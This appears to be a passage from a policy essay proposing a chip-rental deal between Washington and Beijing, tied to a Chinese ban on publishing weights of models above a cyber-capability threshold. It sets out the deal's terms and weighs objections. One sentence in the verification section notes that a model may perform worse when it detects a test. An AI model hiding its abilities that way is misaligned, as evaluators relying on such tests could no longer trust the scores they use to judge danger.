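- Product: Approved Chinese companies may rent up to 100,000 Blackwell chips in data centers that American companies run in Singapore and Malaysia.
- Undertaking: Beijing forbids Chinese developers to publish the weights of any model that scores above an agreed level on an agreed test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. American developers make the same commitment voluntarily.
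- Tranches: The companies get the use of 25,000 chips at first and another 25,000 after each quarter without a breach. In the second year the limit rises to 160,000.
- Controls not for sale: Washington publishes a list that includes chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory and outright sales of Blackwell or newer chips. It also agrees not to use the rentals in disputes over tariffs or minerals.
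- Allies: Singapore and Malaysia agree to admit auditors. Washington consults the Netherlands and Japan before it makes the offer.
- Sellers: The cloud companies sign contracts for the full period. If Washington suspends the deal, they may rent the chips to other customers, and the government covers their losses in the meantime.
- Reimposition: Washington may suspend access 30 days after a written finding that names the model and gives its test score. If it suspends access for any other reason, China's undertaking lapses.
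- Duration: Congress writes an exception into the AI Overwatch Act, and the deal ends on December 31, 2028, three weeks before the next president takes office.

At Epoch's price of about $40,000 a chip, the first 100,000 would cost the cloud companies $4 billion. Other customers want Blackwell chips, so the companies would run less risk than Nvidia did with the H20, which nobody else wanted. The offer needs the American commitment because a criminal can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one. The commitment is voluntary because a legal ban on publishing models would raise the free speech problem McGuire described.

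### Whether the offer survives the objections

American testers could download any published Chinese model and run the agreed test on it without entering China or knowing which chips the developer had used. Much of the objection that China's promises cannot be verified therefore does not apply to this undertaking. The testers would still have to look for hidden abilities, because a model may perform worse when it detects a test, and users can add skills by training it further.

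The undertaking is easy to check because it covers only what Chinese companies publish, but that also means it would do nothing about a dangerous model that the Chinese government kept for itself or that a spy stole. After a breach, no one could recall the published weights. Washington could stop the next tranche, but that would do little to make up for the release if the model was dangerous enough.

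The objection that the deal arms a rival is more serious. Feith (2026), who worked on China policy in the first Trump administration, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that compute would probably decide the competition in AI. If 100,000 chips had the average computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output in Epoch's figures, they would equal about 390,000 H100s. That is less than 2 percent of what Nvidia makes in a year, but 44 percent of what Huawei makes. The rentals could also free more of Huawei's Ascend chips for the Chinese army, even if the auditors kept the army off the rented chips.

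Washington has already been willing to give China more than the rental would, and for less in return. The 879,000 chips it approved for China by May would have gone to Chinese buyers permanently, in exchange for a share of the revenue. Under the rental, the chips would stay in American hands, and access would end soon after a breach. Anyone who opposes giving China any extra compute will still reject the offer, but should object even more to the licenses.

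Beijing might well refuse, because it would see the rentals as returning only part of what Chinese companies had until November, with new conditions attached. It also prefers Chinese chips, and the Fudan researchers' complaint about conditional approval would apply to every tranche. But Chinese companies clearly want the capacity, and Beijing could present a rule on dangerous models as its own policy. Eliot Chen's objection to Mallaby would still apply, since Chinese companies may stop publishing their best models anyway.

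Bessent is well placed to find out privately, but he would have to overcome a remark Trump made that month. HeadTopics reports that Trump told Fox News the United States could allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Chinese officials who believe this can wait and promise nothing. A congressional ban would make waiting less attractive, but it would also rule out the rentals unless Congress agreed to the exception.
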